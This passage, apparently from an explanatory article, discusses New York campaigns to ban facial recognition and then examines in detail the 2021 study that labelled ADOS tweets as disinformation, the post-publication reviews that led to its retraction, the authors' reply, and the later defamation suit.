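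Equal accuracy would not guarantee equal treatment by the police either. In *Statement of Bertram Lee, Counsel for Media and Technology*, Lee quotes research showing that Black men are over-represented in the mugshot databases that many police systems search. Even if the software made mistakes at the same rate for every race, more of the people it wrongly picked out would be Black.

The best argument against a ban is safety. NLIHC's *Representatives Clarke (D-NY), Pressley (D-MA), and Tlaib Introduce Bill* (2025), a notice from a housing coalition that endorsed H.R. 3060, accepts that the technology may improve security. A ban would overrule any tenants who want it because they worry about break-ins. But ordinary locks and cameras provide some of that security without identifying everyone who comes home, and tenants who need subsidised housing can't easily move out if they object to the technology.

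Nkonde wrote about facial recognition in Brooklyn in *Automated Anti-Blackness* (2020), an article in a Harvard student journal. In January 2021, Amnesty International named AI for the People as a partner in Ban the Scan, alongside the New York Civil Liberties Union, the city's Public Advocate and several others. In her statement for the launch, Nkonde objected to facial recognition as surveillance that puts innocent New Yorkers on "a perpetual line up".

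The campaign later widened from police use to private buildings. In October 2023, 17 groups were pressing the City Council for a ban, and a speaker from the New York Civil Liberties Union said people should be free of biometric surveillance in homes, shops and health care, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *17 Civil Rights Groups Launch NYC Campaign To Ban Facial Recognition* (2023).

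## What did its study of disinformation aimed at Black voters claim, and why was it retracted?

In January 2021 Nkonde and nine co-authors published a study of Twitter posts about American Descendants of Slavery (ADOS), a US movement for reparations. They concluded that ADOS was using the news to turn Black voters against the Democratic Party, and they called this disinformation. The *HKS Misinformation Review*, a journal at the Harvard Kennedy School, retracted the study that December after two reviewers found that the data didn't support its main conclusions.

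### What ADOS wanted in 2020

Yvette Carnell, a former Democratic staffer, and Antonio Moore, a lawyer, founded the movement in 2016. They want reparations for Black Americans descended from people enslaved in the United States, but not for Black immigrants who came voluntarily. They also want the census to count the two groups separately, as ABC News reported in January 2020.

Their plan for that year's election was to vote for Democrats in down-ballot races but withhold the presidential vote unless the nominee adopted what Moore called a "black agenda". Carnell told CNN in August 2020 that this meant a reparations plan with a budget, and that "we haven't encouraged anyone to stay home". A Michigan Democrat who followed the advice would have voted for senator and left the presidential line blank, which would have deprived Joe Biden of a vote without lowering turnout.

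ADOS had many Black critics. The rapper Talib Kweli, who supports reparations, told ABC News that the founders sincerely wanted them but were "clearly anti-black immigrant". Until 2019 Carnell sat on the board of Progressives for Immigration Reform, a group with links to anti-immigration advocates. She denied having become a conservative and said she had voted for Obama and Clinton. ABC News also wrote that some people might call the founders' behaviour on Twitter targeted harassment.

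### How the study worked

In *Disinformation creep*, Nkonde, Rodriguez, Cortana and colleagues (2021) used the title phrase for a method of persuasion that slightly distorts real grievances and real news until they serve a different political end, which may hurt the people with those grievances. The authors accepted the case for reparations but complained that ADOS used it to draw Black voters away from the party that most of them supported.

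They had two sets of tweets. The first was 534,000 tweets scraped from Twitter, all posted between November 2019 and September 2020 and containing #ADOS or one of two rarer terms. The second was 1.36 million tweets from Twitter's full public feed, which they accessed through the progressive campaign group MoveOn. Scraping doesn't produce a complete or random sample, so they used the full feed to count tweets per day. The full feed still left out deleted posts, which they estimated at 17% of #ADOS tweets.

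The researchers planned to analyze the tweets in three steps. First, they would roughly sort the tweets into themes using a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Then they would read the tweets in each theme. Finally, they would use machine learning models to check whether the themes held across the whole dataset.

But the published findings are mostly readings of four tweets, one for each finding:

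- **Immigration:** Carnell shared a news story about disease and immigration, with the phrase "borders matter". The authors took this as a play on "Black Lives Matter".
- **Popular culture:** Moore promoted a critique of the film *Black Panther* five days after its star, Chadwick Boseman, died.
- **The presidential race:** an ADOS account explained how to cast a ballot without choosing a president.
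- **The Democratic Party:** Carnell attacked Biden and Kamala Harris over criminal justice, and complained that neither Harris nor Barack Obama was a descendant of American slavery.

The authors also claimed that ADOS had been largely silent about COVID-19, which was hitting Black communities especially hard. They took this as a sign that it didn't really work on behalf of Black Americans. The claim fits poorly with the first of their four examples, which is about COVID-19.

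The researchers said openly that, from the tweets about news that had caused a spike in activity, they "chose the ones that best illustrated the point we wanted to make". Examples chosen this way can reasonably illustrate a finding that other evidence has already established, but they are poor evidence for the finding itself, because half a million tweets will include four that fit almost any story.

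The authors don't identify a false statement in any of the four. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, and instructions for leaving one line of a ballot blank are accurate. The authors objected to the founders' advice to voters and the way they talked about immigrants, which are fair things to criticise in a political movement but aren't disinformation.

The authors also called the down-ballot advice a threat to Black turnout, although people who follow it still vote. They pointed to Michigan in 2016, where more than 75,000 voters left the presidential line blank and Donald Trump won by about 10,000 votes. Blank votes can therefore matter in a close state, but the count covers voters of every race and doesn't record why they left the line blank.

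The passage on Russia was worse. The authors wrote that it was "natural to suspect ADOS of being propped up by Russian activity", then set the question aside. Their methods section mentions a test to estimate how many of the accounts were bots, but they reported no result. They should have published the result or dropped the suspicion.

MoveOn employed five of the ten authors. It had supported the Democratic presidential campaign and helped to collect the data, and the paper declared both facts. Disclosing them was right, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest, because employees of a group that wanted the Democrat to win had helped to decide that calls to withhold votes from the Democrat were disinformation.

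### The two reviews

ADOS published a rebuttal in June 2021. It called the paper part of a smear campaign and demanded an apology and a retraction, according to Moguldom's *Harvard Paper Claims ADOS Not Encouraging Automatic Black Democrat Voting Is Disinformation Creep*. The journal then asked Alexei Abrahams, a data scientist at the Kennedy School, to assess the complaints.

Abrahams (2021), in *Post-publication review*, used the authors' list of tweet numbers to download 489,838 tweets, or 91.5% of the scraped set. He sided with the authors on some points. ADOS had objected to the paper's focus on Moore and Carnell, but they were the two most retweeted users in the data, with 7.74% and 5.77% of all retweets. ADOS had also objected to being linked to Foundational Black Americans, a group that favours not voting at all. The ADOS website did disown that group, but Abrahams found from archived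 copies that the disclaimer had been added only weeks before the paper came out.

He agreed with ADOS on the main points. The authors had run a topic model but never reported what it found, so readers couldn't tell whether it had affected the conclusions. They also hadn't defended their readings of the tweets. "Borders matter," for example, might simply mean that borders are important. And they had given no reason for treating Harris's ancestry, rather than her record as a prosecutor, as the main point of Carnell's attack.

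Abrahams also suggested an innocent explanation for the spikes. Suppose Carnell posts ten #ADOS tweets every day. On a quiet day few people join in, but on the day Biden picks Harris, thousands do. The total jumps even though Carnell has done nothing new. To show a strategy, the authors needed evidence that the founders themselves used the hashtag more often around big news, and they had not tried to find any. Even if they had found it, Abrahams thought, timing posts to reach a large audience is common and fairly harmless.

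The paper's clearest error is its claim that Boseman's death "barely registered" in the ADOS conversation. Both founders had posted condolences. Carnell's tweet included #ADOS, so it was in the dataset, but the authors didn't mention it. Moore's tweet did not include the hashtag, so the search missed it. Searching for a movement's slogan misses what its members post without it, including condolences, which can make them look indifferent.

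Abrahams found the same problem with COVID-19. In February 2020 Moore had posted a YouTube video urging viewers to take the virus seriously and warning them against a rumour that Black people were genetically protected, but a study of tweets could not capture it.

The journal next commissioned an outside review from Bruce Desmarais, a political scientist at Penn State. Desmarais (2021), in a second *Post-publication review*, tested how much the hashtag search had missed:

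1. He downloaded the original tweets that he could still get, 246,793 of them.
2. He picked 500 accounts from these at random, giving a better chance to accounts that had posted more.
3. He collected those accounts' other tweets from the period, with or without the hashtag, which gave him 335,092.
4. He cut this set down to match the original sample's number of tweets on each day, then searched both for the same words.

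| Share of tweets mentioning | Original #ADOS sample | Same users' wider tweets |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, whole period | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Boseman, 29 August 2020 | about 4% | about 5% |

The Boseman result is hard to dispute. One tweet in 20 is a lot for a single person, and even a sample like the study's gives one in 25. The study had counted #ADOS tweets on 28 August, the day he died, but his death wasn't announced until about 10 pm Eastern that night.

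The COVID-19 result is less decisive. Desmarais compared the ADOS figure only with tweets from 20 Senate candidates, who mentioned the virus in about 11% of their tweets in October 2020, when cases were rising and they were running for office. The ADOS figure is also lower because it averages over a period that began before the virus was known. And a word count measures attention rather than concern, so it would include a tweet blaming immigrants for the disease. Still, the 4.6% figure shows that ADOS tweets did mention the virus.

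Desmarais recovered only about half of the original tweets, far fewer than Abrahams had managed less than two weeks earlier, and he didn't explain why. A different half might have given slightly different percentages.

His criticism of the paper was milder than its retraction might suggest. He declined to judge its readings of the tweets, which he considered outside his expertise. He wrote that if he had reviewed the paper before publication, he would have advised the authors to drop the numbers and concentrate on the tweets. That would have fixed the problems he found, but not the ones Abrahams found.

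### The retraction and the authors' reply

HKS Misinformation Review retracted the paper on 20 December 2021. According to its *Retraction note to: Disinformation creep* (2021), some of the paper's principal conclusions "cannot be considered reliable or valid". The editors had accepted a text that included the sentence about choosing tweets to fit the point. They admitted that their editorial process had failed and promised to examine their practices.

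The authors had already conceded, in a long reply to the journal, that they had used the volume of tweets from thousands of people to support claims about the rhetoric of two. They also acknowledged that they could not prove what anyone intended and had never settled who speaks for ADOS: its founders, its local chapters, everyone who uses the hashtag or everyone with that ancestry. They explained that the topic model and other computing had been early exploration, not the source of the findings. This answers Abrahams's question about the model but makes the paper look worse, because the methods section had presented the findings as the product of all these methods together.

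They replaced the original conclusions with a narrower one, that the #ADOS content with the most engagement was about grievances over identity rather than about policy or culture. They accepted that some of this engagement might be hostile to ADOS, and that it might have had no effect outside Twitter. The new claim could well be true, but they hadn't shown it. To do that, they would have needed to sort a sample of tweets into those categories and compare the engagement each one got.

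They replied to Desmarais that they had tried studying networks of users and given up, because journalists and politicians follow ADOS accounts without supporting the movement. This is a good objection to sampling followers, but it does little to weaken his figures, because he sampled people who used the hashtag, mostly those who used it often.

The authors also accused the reviewers of lacking cultural knowledge. Most of the team could have described themselves as American descendants of slavery, and they were sure that a Black audience would hear "Black Lives Matter" in "borders matter". They may be right, since people who know a community notice things that outsiders miss. But they acknowledged that they had not tested this. They could have shown the tweet to Black Twitter users and asked what it meant. Cultural knowledge also doesn't change the counts for Boseman and COVID-19.

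The researchers' angriest charge was that ADOS supporters had organised a harassment campaign against them and Harvard, and that the journal was rewarding it. They also suspected racial and gender bias. If the harassment happened as they described, Harvard should have protected them from it, but that is no reason to leave an unsupported conclusion in print. Their complaint about timing was stronger, because the journal promised fast publication, accepted the paper, and examined the methods closely only after the study's subjects objected.

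After learning of the decision, Nkonde wrote to the journal in her own name on 15 December. She asked the editors to let the authors correct the paper instead, and warned that a retraction could end the careers of Black women scholars. She also complained that the journal had not responded to the authors' reply until it told them of the retraction. Desmarais's advice gave some support to her request for a correction, but her letter didn't address any specific error the reviewers had found.

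### The #VoteDownCOVID campaign

The study was part of a campaign to counter the messages it described. The team recruited activists and media makers in Philadelphia with large online followings and helped them create and spread messages against voter suppression under the hashtag #VoteDownCOVID. They worked online and offline, with a grant from MoveOn.

In her letter, Nkonde said that Black-led groups across the Philadelphia area had used the research and defeated ADOS's calls to boycott the election. She gave no figures, and the paper had left the campaign's results to future work. Its authors had also written that ADOS's own effect on the election would be hard to establish, so it is also hard to know whether anyone defeated its boycott calls.

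Researchers could have run a rough test by comparing the share of ballots with no presidential vote in Philadelphia's mostly Black precincts with the share in similar precincts elsewhere. But even a low share in Philadelphia might only have meant that few people there had listened to ADOS.

### The lawsuit

Carnell and Moore sued for defamation in July 2022. The Harvard Crimson reported that August that the defendants were Harvard, the Kennedy School, its Shorenstein Center (which publishes the journal), MoveOn and the individual authors. The founders said they had lost their reputations and earning capacity and suffered emotional distress because of the article. Leo Carney, who co-founded the movement's Mississippi branch, wrote in the Mississippi Free Press that the article had also hurt the organisation's local outreach.

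The parties settled in May 2023, according to an editor's note in The College Fix's *Harvard 'misinformation' journal sued for defamation, false statements*, which cites court records but gives no terms. The settlement didn't establish whether the article was defamatory, and neither did the retraction, because a conclusion can be badly supported without meeting the legal test for defamation.

### Stronger evidence of disinformation aimed at Black voters

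The retracted paper cites much better evidence that others have targeted Black voters. In 2019 the US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that Russian operatives trying to influence the 2016 election had targeted African Americans more than any other group. Some posed as Black Americans online and tried to discourage people from supporting Hillary Clinton.

The paper also cites a 2020 investigation by Britain's Channel 4 News, which found that Trump's 2016 campaign had aimed Facebook advertisements at 3.5 million Black Americans to deter them from voting. The authors thought this might have changed the election result, but the number of people targeted doesn't show how many of them didn't vote.

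The Russian case is the clearest example of disinformation, because the operatives lied about who they were. Carnell and Moore posted under their own names and were open about what they wanted in return for a vote.
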